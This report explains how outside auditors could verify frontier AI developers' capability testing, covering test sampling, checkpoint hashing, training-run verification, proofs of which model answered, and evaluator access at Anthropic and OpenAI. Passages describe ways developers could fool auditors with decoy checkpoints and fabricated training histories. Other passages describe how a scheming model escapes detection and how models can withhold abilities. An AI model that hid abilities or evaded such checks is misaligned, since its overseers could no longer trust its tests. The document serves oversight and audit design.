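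Under AS 2201, financial auditors can judge a control effective even if it occasionally fails. Small errors in invoices usually add up to a small error in the accounts, but a hundred punctual tests don't make up for a missed test of the one checkpoint that could shut down hospitals. If the developer missed exactly one of its 400 tests, a sample of 59 has a 15% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 75% chance. The auditor would have to examine 380 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

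So the auditor should examine every high-stakes test and sample only the rest. The high-stakes group should include at least:

- every test of the most capable model in training at the time;
- every score inside the early-warning margin or just below the alarm;
- every late, cancelled, repeated or waived test;
- the last test before each release or wider internal use.

The auditor shouldn't pick the high-stakes tests by score alone, because an understated score would put a dangerous checkpoint in the low-stakes group. If 40 of 400 tests are high-stakes, the auditor checks all 40 and 59 of the other 360, for a total of 99. Even if the auditor finds no lapse in those 59, as many as 16 of the 360 could still be defective, so the auditor must be prepared to defend the judgement that none of them could have hidden a disaster.

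The auditor should also sample from the list of tests that were due, since a missed test leaves no record. That list is only as complete as the company's record of its training runs, so the auditor needs to examine that record separately. The auditor can at least obtain a written statement from management that it has disclosed every run. IAASB requires a general statement of this kind, and a refusal to give one is a warning sign.

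### Grading the failures

The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material error in its accounts in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough for the attention of the company's board. In capability monitoring, a material weakness would be a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a model will cross a threshold without the responsible person knowing in time to act.

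The grade of a failure depends on what it could have led to. If the developer skipped six weeks of tests during reinforcement learning, that is a material weakness even if the model proves harmless. If the head of safety recorded a decision a day late while the run was already paused, that might be a significant deficiency. If a record omits the number of attempts but the logs still show that number, that is a minor deficiency. Several lesser failures can also combine into a material weakness, such as when a company with a small early-warning margin runs its tests slightly late.

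A flaw in one control can be less severe if another control is precise enough to catch the same problem. A daily automated hacking test might make up for a late fortnightly one, but a daily perplexity reading would not. Some findings point strongly to a material weakness: fraud by senior managers, ineffective oversight by the board, or a serious error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed. For example, the auditor's engineers might get a checkpoint to complete 72 tasks when the company had recorded it completing 38.

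A year without alarms isn't evidence that the monitoring works, because weak models or weak tests could also produce that result. Financial auditors likewise aren't allowed to infer that a control is effective just because they found no errors in the accounts.

Under AS 2201, one material weakness requires an adverse opinion, which states that the controls are not effective. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor has to decline to give an opinion or withdraw. IAASB also allows a qualified conclusion, in which the auditor approves everything "except for" a problem that isn't pervasive. AS 2201's stricter rule is better for capability monitoring, because a qualified conclusion could treat a missed test as a minor exception when it may have been the only test that mattered.

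A company that fixes a weakness will want someone to confirm the fix before the next annual audit. The PCAOB's *AS 6115* describes a voluntary engagement in which the auditor reports only on whether a particular weakness still exists. A quick follow-up like this would be even more useful to an AI developer, which may finish its next model within months.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

An outside review can cover much less than this, as METR's October 2025 account of its work on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone fine-tune it for harmful purposes. OpenAI did such fine-tuning itself to test whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

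OpenAI set a narrow scope. Reviewers could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, as long as these concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI initially shared a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which it had tried the method first.

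METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the High classification might depend on this one test. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely and reported how much refusals affected the results.

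| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning or the procedure for registering them.

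METR therefore could not check whether the results crossed OpenAI's own threshold, or whether OpenAI had set that threshold before seeing the results. As a compromise, METR suggested that a company could update its thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication.

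In an auditor's terms, METR tested the design of one procedure. Its review improved that procedure before the release, despite the short time available. But METR did not rerun the tests or check how the company made its decision. ISAE 3000 also would not allow an assurance conclusion based on criteria that readers can't see.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which can help readers tell a review like METR's from a full audit. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

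| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Ability to query several versions of a model; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; capabilities that need skilled elicitation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing and decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
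| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

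At AAL-1, an auditor could query the made-up developer's checkpoints and report after three weeks that none of them reliably carried out a new kind of attack. The auditor would take most of the developer's statements on trust and could say little about how it monitors its other models, so some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could do most of the checks in this section. The auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests, compare decision records with what staff say, and verify that the tested model is the one in use. This would expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined. But the auditor would have to assume that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

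An auditor at AAL-3 no longer has to rely on samples for the most important claims. The auditor could account for the company's computing to confirm that it had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and would review major decisions as the company made them. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat with every resource it has. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

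They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought that with enough investment, AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against the company.

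An auditor might have complete evidence about test dates and almost none about elicitation, but a reader couldn't learn that from a single "AAL-2" for the whole audit. The levels would be more informative if auditors assigned one to each claim, much as ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions.

### The industry's more flexible view

The Frontier Model Forum recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate" to complement a developer's internal work, with the developer choosing the time and depth instead of following fixed levels. It describes three purposes for these assessments. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or checking the reasoning behind a safety claim. They can use their own methods to look for problems, including by trying to break the safeguards. They can also add expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum's report excludes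 auditing and regulatory compliance, so it takes no position on most of the steps above.

Flexibility is reasonable because few organisations can do this work well, methods change quickly, and a weak model doesn't justify months of outside scrutiny. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer decides how far away a model is, using the same tests that an outsider would be there to check. It would be better to require a basic outside check of every frontier model and leave the depth of any further work to judgement.

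The Forum's advice on reviewing a safety argument is useful to any auditor. It lists common errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favourable results, and assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks.

### A model opinion

An auditor might write the following about an imaginary developer, Larkfield AI. The example follows the form of ISAE 3000, with separate conclusions, but applies the PCAOB's stricter rule to material weaknesses.

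> To the board of Larkfield AI and the readers of its safety framework: We examined whether Larkfield tested its models for hacking ability during training between 1 January and 31 December, recorded the scores accurately and acted on them. We used the company's published testing plan as our criteria. Larkfield's management is responsible for the monitoring, and we are responsible for our conclusions. We provide reasonable assurance on timing and decisions, and in our opinion Larkfield's controls over them were not effective. Of 400 tests due, we examined all 40 that we judged high-stakes and a random 59 of the rest. One high-stakes test in March took place 19 days late. The previous score was 38, and at the model's fastest recorded rate of improvement it could have passed the threshold of 70 before anyone tested it. This is a material weakness. We found no other lapse. We provide only limited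 assurance on the accuracy of scores, which is substantially lower because we did less work on this question. We repeated 12 tests. Our scores were higher in seven cases and lower in five, and no difference was larger than chance would explain. Nothing came to our attention that suggests Larkfield misreported a score. We also concealed an ability in three checkpoints, and Larkfield's evaluation team found it in two. We class the miss as a significant deficiency, and we express no conclusion on whether the recorded scores show everything the models can do. Larkfield gave us computing logs only for the training runs it disclosed, so we express no conclusion on whether it disclosed every run. We do not conclude that any Larkfield model is safe.

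## Examining the training run itself

The auditor of the imaginary Larkfield AI expressed no conclusion on whether the company had disclosed every training run, because Larkfield handed over computing logs only for the runs on its own list. An auditor in that position can check every listed test carefully and still not know about an unlisted run. Larkfield might also have left out a bad result, or a checkpoint from a run it did disclose.

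Accountants call the missing property completeness, and they test for it by starting in the warehouse and checking that each delivery appears in the books. They work in the other direction, from the books to the deliveries, when they want to know whether recorded sales are real. An auditor testing an AI developer's records for completeness could start with the computing cluster, since nobody can train a frontier model without occupying thousands of chips for weeks. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the information that auditors should be able to see.

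### Accounting for the chips

The figures in this example are illustrative. A cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the cluster performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

Over 90 days, that comes to 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The company's logged training runs account for 2.5 × 10^26, which leaves about a fifth, or 6 × 10^25, unexplained. That is enough for about three training runs the size of GPT-4's, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25. A single hidden run that used all of it would be below California's threshold of 10^26 but six times the European threshold of 10^25.

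Before accusing anyone, the auditor should check the 40%. If the chips really achieved 32%, the cluster performed only 2.5 × 10^26 operations and there is no gap at all. It is safer to count chip-hours first, using the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. This cluster had 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the scheduler shows that the logged runs used 174 million of them. The company might explain the other 42 million like this:

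| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests from customers and staff | 18 | Request logs and customers' bills |
| Small experiments | 9 | The scheduler's job list, with the code and owner of each job |
| Work lost in crashes and then repeated | 7 | Restart logs; training steps that appear twice |
| Chips idle or under repair | 5 | Power readings and repair tickets |
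| Unexplained | 3 | None |

Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that answering requests takes far less bandwidth between chips than training does, so network records can help an auditor tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering requests. The auditor should therefore match the 18 million chip-hours to requests that somebody actually made. A company could also disguise one training run as many small experiments, so the auditor should add up the compute used by any jobs that start from one another's checkpoints.

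The last 3 million chip-hours would supply about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which is little for pretraining a frontier model but plenty for fine-tuning one on hacking tasks. A reconciliation like this can only rule out hidden runs above a certain size, and the auditor's report should state that size.

It also can't account for chips that the company never mentioned. Purchase records, leases, cloud-computing invoices and electricity bills would reveal most of them, and the company's financial auditor already has access to these. The auditor can also pick a few engineers at random, ask what they trained in March, and look for those runs on the list.

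With a full list of runs, the auditor can look for missing checkpoints. Training code usually saves them at a fixed interval. If it saves one every 1,000 steps and the run took 120,000 steps, the company should have 120 checkpoints, or a record of who deleted any that are missing and when. Engineers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from it with different data, which splits the run into two branches. Branches need particular attention because the abandoned one may have produced the more dangerous model, and its weights may still be on the company's disks.

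### Checkpoint fingerprints

Even if the company hands over the right number of checkpoints, the auditor needs to know that nobody has swapped one for a weaker model. The auditor can check this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string and takes little computation. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a checkpoint of several terabytes. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches.

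Suppose a developer hashes its week-four checkpoint on the day it saves it and emails the 64-character hash to the auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the weights. A year later, the developer hands over a file and the auditor hashes it. If the two hashes match, this is the file that existed on that day. If the developer published the hash instead, anyone could make the same comparison.

Developers can deposit hashes of test records in the same way, but they should add a long random string to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who knows that a record contains only a score from 0 to 100 can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Developers should reveal the string only when they reveal the score.

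One string can also cover thousands of files. In a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each file, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single string, the root, remains. To prove later that one of 1,000 checkpoints was in the tree, the developer needs to show only about ten of the intermediate hashes.

A matching hash proves only that the developer had this exact file by the deposit date. The developer may have trained the model on different data from what it claims, or tested a different file. It could have deposited a weak decoy from the start. It could also deposit the hashes of ten versions and later reveal the weakest, so the auditor should number the deposits and ask for an explanation of every one. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since saving the same model in a different number format changes the hash.

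Companies have tried selling this idea. *As more governments look at AI rules, Accenture tests software* (Albergotti, 2024) describes a product from EQTY Lab, a Los Angeles startup, that fingerprints a model's components, its later fine-tuning and its benchmark results, and stores the fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. EQTY chose a blockchain because having a government agency or a company keep the records would add cost and complexity. An annual audit already involves an outside party who can keep the records, so a dated email to that party would be enough.

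### Re-running part of the training

To catch a decoy, the auditor has to check that a checkpoint came from the run the developer describes. Repeating the whole run would confirm this, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. They propose that the developer hand over a training transcript, consisting of the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints, and that a verifier check parts of it.

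The most direct check is to load one checkpoint, train it on the data that supposedly came next, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences. The verifier divides the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved between checkpoints. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.3 units apart, the error is 3%. The verifier accepts the result if the error is within an agreed tolerance.

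Re-running segments takes too much computation to do often, so Choi and colleagues add a test that takes little enough to run on every segment. For each segment, the verifier measures how much better the model predicts that segment's text than similar text it was never trained on. Because a model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on, this advantage should jump at the checkpoint saved right after the segment and then fade. If the developer made up the checkpoints or skipped much of the data, the jump will be missing or too small. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one.

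A dishonest developer could still construct a false training history. For example, it could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the final model, or design training examples that push the weights wherever it likes. The remedy is to have the developer fix the random seed and the data order before training, in a way the verifier can check.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For the runs in the illustrative cluster, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or slightly less than a day of the cluster's time. The checks give the auditor good evidence against large lies but almost none against small ones. Choi and colleagues expect their methods to miss changes that affect only a few data points, and they don't claim that the methods are provably secure. This is a weakness for capability monitoring, because a modest number of well-chosen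 hacking exercises might matter more than a large amount of ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because the model produces much of the training data itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the protocol doesn't apply when the developer can't know all the data before training. The made-up model went from 31 hacking tasks to 54 during this kind of training. In principle, a developer could save every attempt the model made, and a verifier could check both that the checkpoint produced those attempts and that training on them produced the next checkpoint. This would require a reliable way to verify a model's output as well as its training.

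In *OVIG* (2026), the developer deposits a Merkle root covering its checkpoints before anyone draws the intervals to be checked, so it can't alter the checkpoints after learning which intervals were drawn. *SciCheck* (2026) also reduces storage. After each pass through the data, the trainer deposits a root, a random draw picks the segments to keep, and the trainer deletes the rest. A frontier developer may go through most of its pretraining data only once, so it would have to deposit and draw more than once per pass. Deletion also means that an auditor who later wants to test an old checkpoint for dangerous capabilities may find that it no longer exists.

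Another way to save storage is to keep fewer checkpoints and rebuild the missing ones on request, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes. A rebuilt checkpoint has to match the original bit for bit, or its hash will differ, so the developer must keep its hardware and software consistent and avoid calculations whose results vary. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), checking should take much less work than repeating the run, though the work grows in proportion to the run's length. The paper's method lets the verifier inspect the starting weights but does not cover how the developer produced them, so a model that began with a hidden hacking ability could pass.

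In all these designs, the developer still chooses which runs to submit. Shavit's proposal would use the hardware to detect undeclared runs. Firmware, a chip's built-in software, would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains each fingerprint. If a hidden run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips and left a fingerprint on each, an inspector who examined 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build an undeclared cluster.

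This proposal addresses the completeness problem most fully, but it is also the furthest from use. Shavit presents it as a design with open problems. He acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that the system can't detect small runs, including fine-tuning. He also wants it to withstand cheating by national governments, a much harder requirement than an auditor of one company normally faces.

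### Proving which model answered

An outside tester who queries a model over the internet can't tell what is producing the answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example from June 2026. According to the system card for Anthropic's model Fable, the model's performance would silently degrade if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. An evaluator who measured Fable's skill at AI research through the ordinary service might therefore have unknowingly underestimated it.

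On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help auditors, regulators and anyone checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

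Anthropic and its collaborators tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these measurements:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
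| Computing per chip, compared with ordinary use | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Preparing the fingerprint | 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number of tokens.

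A developer could afford this for important tests. If each of the 100 hacking tasks used its full limit of 20 million tokens, proving all 2 billion tokens at 110 tokens a second would take about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. A larger model would cost more. The main obstacle is that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and an agent breaking into a network needs a far longer context.

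FlashProve also proves the output of a slightly different model from the one companies run. It uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas ordinary services use decimal approximations and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model or accept a looser check. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it with Claude.

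Other prototypes make different compromises. *Sable* (2026) covers a complete reply, including random sampling and the point where the model stops. With FlashProve, someone could cut a reply short and it would still pass as a shorter reply. But Sable's main proof reveals some information about the computation, and its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger. Attestable, a company, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters. The company calls these alpha results and hasn't published the total proving time or how much memory the prover needs, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

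*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the provider's normal arithmetic unchanged and proves a random sample of the steps. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song argues that this is tolerable because realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the computation. These are an independent researcher's own claims, and the main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

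An auditor working inside the company may not need cryptographic proofs. Song notes that simpler methods, such as running the model again with the same random seed, work well for a verifier who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Unlike a customer, an auditor can ask for all three. Cryptographic proofs are more valuable to outsiders whom the company won't trust with its weights, such as a rival developer or a foreign government. Even a perfect proof only identifies the model that answered, which could be weaker than the company's best checkpoint.

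### Training-run assessments

Verifying a run's history doesn't show why a model became more capable or how the developer responded. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three kinds of assessment in which outsiders would examine the post-training that leads up to a frontier release.

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or give the assessor direct access, which is more useful because the assessor can follow up on anything odd.
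- In a data inspection, the assessor studies what went into training, such as example answers, reinforcement learning tasks, the scoring of attempts and the attempts themselves.
- In a process review, the developer documents each time it changed course during the run, what it had observed, and what it did about it.

Apollo is concerned about scheming. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and testers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A final checkpoint might meet both conditions even if an earlier one didn't, because a bad tendency can spike during post-training and then disappear from view as training continues. Apollo, which hopes to carry out such assessments itself, considers this likely but is very uncertain.

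Not all of this applies to capabilities. Abilities usually accumulate during training, so the final checkpoint is normally the best evidence of what a released model can do. But only earlier checkpoints can show when the model crossed the alarm threshold, and so whether the developer put safeguards in place in time. They can also reveal an ability that later training taught the model to withhold. If the score on hacking tasks fell from 54 to 40 between two checkpoints, an auditor should find out what the developer trained the model on between them.

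Data inspections carry over almost unchanged. An auditor who sees the training tasks can tell whether a model's score rose because it trained on exercises much like the test, which can happen without the model becoming much more dangerous. The auditor can also tell whether the model trained on exercises that resemble a real attack, which may make it more dangerous without affecting its score.

Process reviews can also catch problems that final test scores miss. Apollo worries that a developer may respond sensibly to each warning sign and still, after many rounds, end up training the model to stop showing the signs. The same could happen with capabilities. If a developer adjusts its training every time the hacking score approaches 50, it could eventually produce a model that fails those 100 tasks but can still break into networks. The final score would look fine, but an auditor would see the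 problem in the log of changes.

### Cost, secrets and volume

Developers object that outside testing delays releases. Apollo replies that assessors can examine a run while it continues, without delaying the launch. This would still take up engineers' time, which is probably scarcer. Apollo doubts that assessments would catch enough bugs to justify the effort, because developers already have strong reasons to find the bugs that hurt their products.

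The objection about trade secrets is more serious. Apollo distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as an algorithmic trick. For bulk data, the assessor can work on the developer's own machines, with a limit on how much data can leave them. No technical barrier can stop an assessor from passing on a trick they have learned, so the developer has to rely on a nondisclosure agreement. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, whose secrets matter less, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The assessor could also send the developer instructions for a grading model and get back only the scores.

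These compromises protect secrets but make the audit less complete. An auditor can learn little about the current model from an old run, and a developer that runs the grading itself could leave out awkward data. The compromises are reasonable for a pilot, but an auditor who gives an opinion on the current year's monitoring should choose the slices at random and check the number of records against the computing logs.

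The volume of data is the easiest objection to answer. Suppose a reinforcement learning run produces 10 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. People could not read them all, but a model that costs $1 per million tokens could read them for $500,000, or a random 1% for $5,000. If one attempt in a thousand involved breaking into a computer, the 1% sample would contain about 100 such attempts, few enough for people to read closely.

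### What is ready to use

| Method | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hashing checkpoints | Ordinary technology; early commercial trials for AI |
| Reconciling computing with training runs | Companies have many of the records, but a full outside reconciliation is still a proposal |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Research prototypes, with published tests on small models |
| Weight fingerprints saved by chips | On paper |
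| Proofs of which model answered | Prototypes, with short contexts or small models |
| Proofs of how much computing a run used | Under discussion among researchers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* |
| Training-run assessments | Developers do parts of them internally; outside work is beginning, including METR's on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |

An auditor can already reconcile chip-hours and check hashes with existing tools, as long as the developer grants access to the records.

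A developer should start depositing hashes of its checkpoints before it settles anything else about its audits, because it can't backdate a deposit. It can still improve its tests next year and rerun them on this year's checkpoints.

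## Auditors' access, right to publish and independence

A developer limits what an auditor can conclude by choosing what the auditor may see. Developers usually also keep some right to remove information from the report, so readers may learn less than the auditor did. An auditor who depends on the developer for money or future access has a reason not to upset the developer.

### Which access answers which question

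Most outside testers have had query access, which means they send a model prompts and read its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access isn't enough. With the weights, an auditor can also fine-tune the model, study its internal activity, and calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past its safeguards. With the training data, code, documents and internal test results, the auditor can examine how the company built the model and aim tests at its likely weak points.

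The made-up developer's model solved 54 hacking tasks in a version without refusals, while the ordinary version solved 41 and refused 19. An auditor who could query only the ordinary version would estimate that the model could solve between 41 and 60 tasks, depending on how many of the refused ones it could do. The alarm is at 50, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had passed it.

Tests that rely on query access alone are especially weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early example from ARC, the organisation that METR grew out of. ARC had tested GPT-4 before its launch, and said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities.

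| Question | Access the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can the released model break into a network? | Queries, with good tools | Little if it succeeds, a lot if it fails |
| Could a thief with the weights get more out of it? | A version without refusals, and fine-tuning | Methods that nobody tried |
| When did the model pass the alarm? | Checkpoints from throughout training, with the original tools | Checkpoints that the developer deleted or never listed |
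| Did the model practise on tasks like the test? | Training data and code | Data outside the auditor's sample |
| Did the head of safety see the score and act? | Messages, decision records, private interviews | Conversations that left no trace |
| Did the company test every model it trained? | Live computing records | Chips that the company never mentioned |

An auditor who sees only documents can check a company's argument but not what the company left out. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, much of the evidence was already in the report's public version, including test results and observations of models in use. An auditor can judge whether such evidence supports the conclusion, but needs to search the company's systems or talk to the people who ran the tests to find out whether a worse result exists.

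Auditors can get deeper access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for this. For example, an auditor could send the developer a fine-tuning job to run on its own machines, then query the resulting model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default offers testers models intended for release, but it has also provided versions with fewer safeguards and the models' raw reasoning when a test required them.

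Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors must disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing this. A tester's finding of no dangerous hacking ability is weak evidence if the tester had the ordinary model for four days, but considerably stronger if they spent two months fine-tuning it.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

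Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

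OpenAI's agreements start from particular questions. Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
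|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff, with company laptops and office space | Six from Apollo; no published number for the others |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | Apollo: agreed models and checkpoints, code, training data and transcripts. METR: samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or its intellectual property. Transluce: anything OpenAI hasn't approved in advance |
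| How long | No announced end date | Apollo: four months |
| Who sets the questions | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Both sides agree the scope; METR sets priorities within it |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Who may publish | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Assessors, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
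| How readers learn of redactions | METR can describe them and dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The Anthropic column covers only METR, which gets the company's most generous terms. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

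Much of Anthropic's programme could concern capabilities. SecureBio's chapter is mainly about what models can help people do, and METR can examine any of Anthropic's risks. METR's redacted November report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published how METR will divide its time between capabilities and alignment.

By contrast, OpenAI's first phase focuses almost entirely on alignment and safeguards, though an assessor with access to checkpoints and transcripts might notice an unexpected ability. Outsiders still test the capabilities of OpenAI's models before release under separate agreements, as SecureBio did with Astra.

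### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers say OpenAI hasn't provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

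METR's agreement is also narrower than METR wanted, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In October, METR had proposed that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the main restrictions the article describes come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

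OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, calls the access deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment.

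OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

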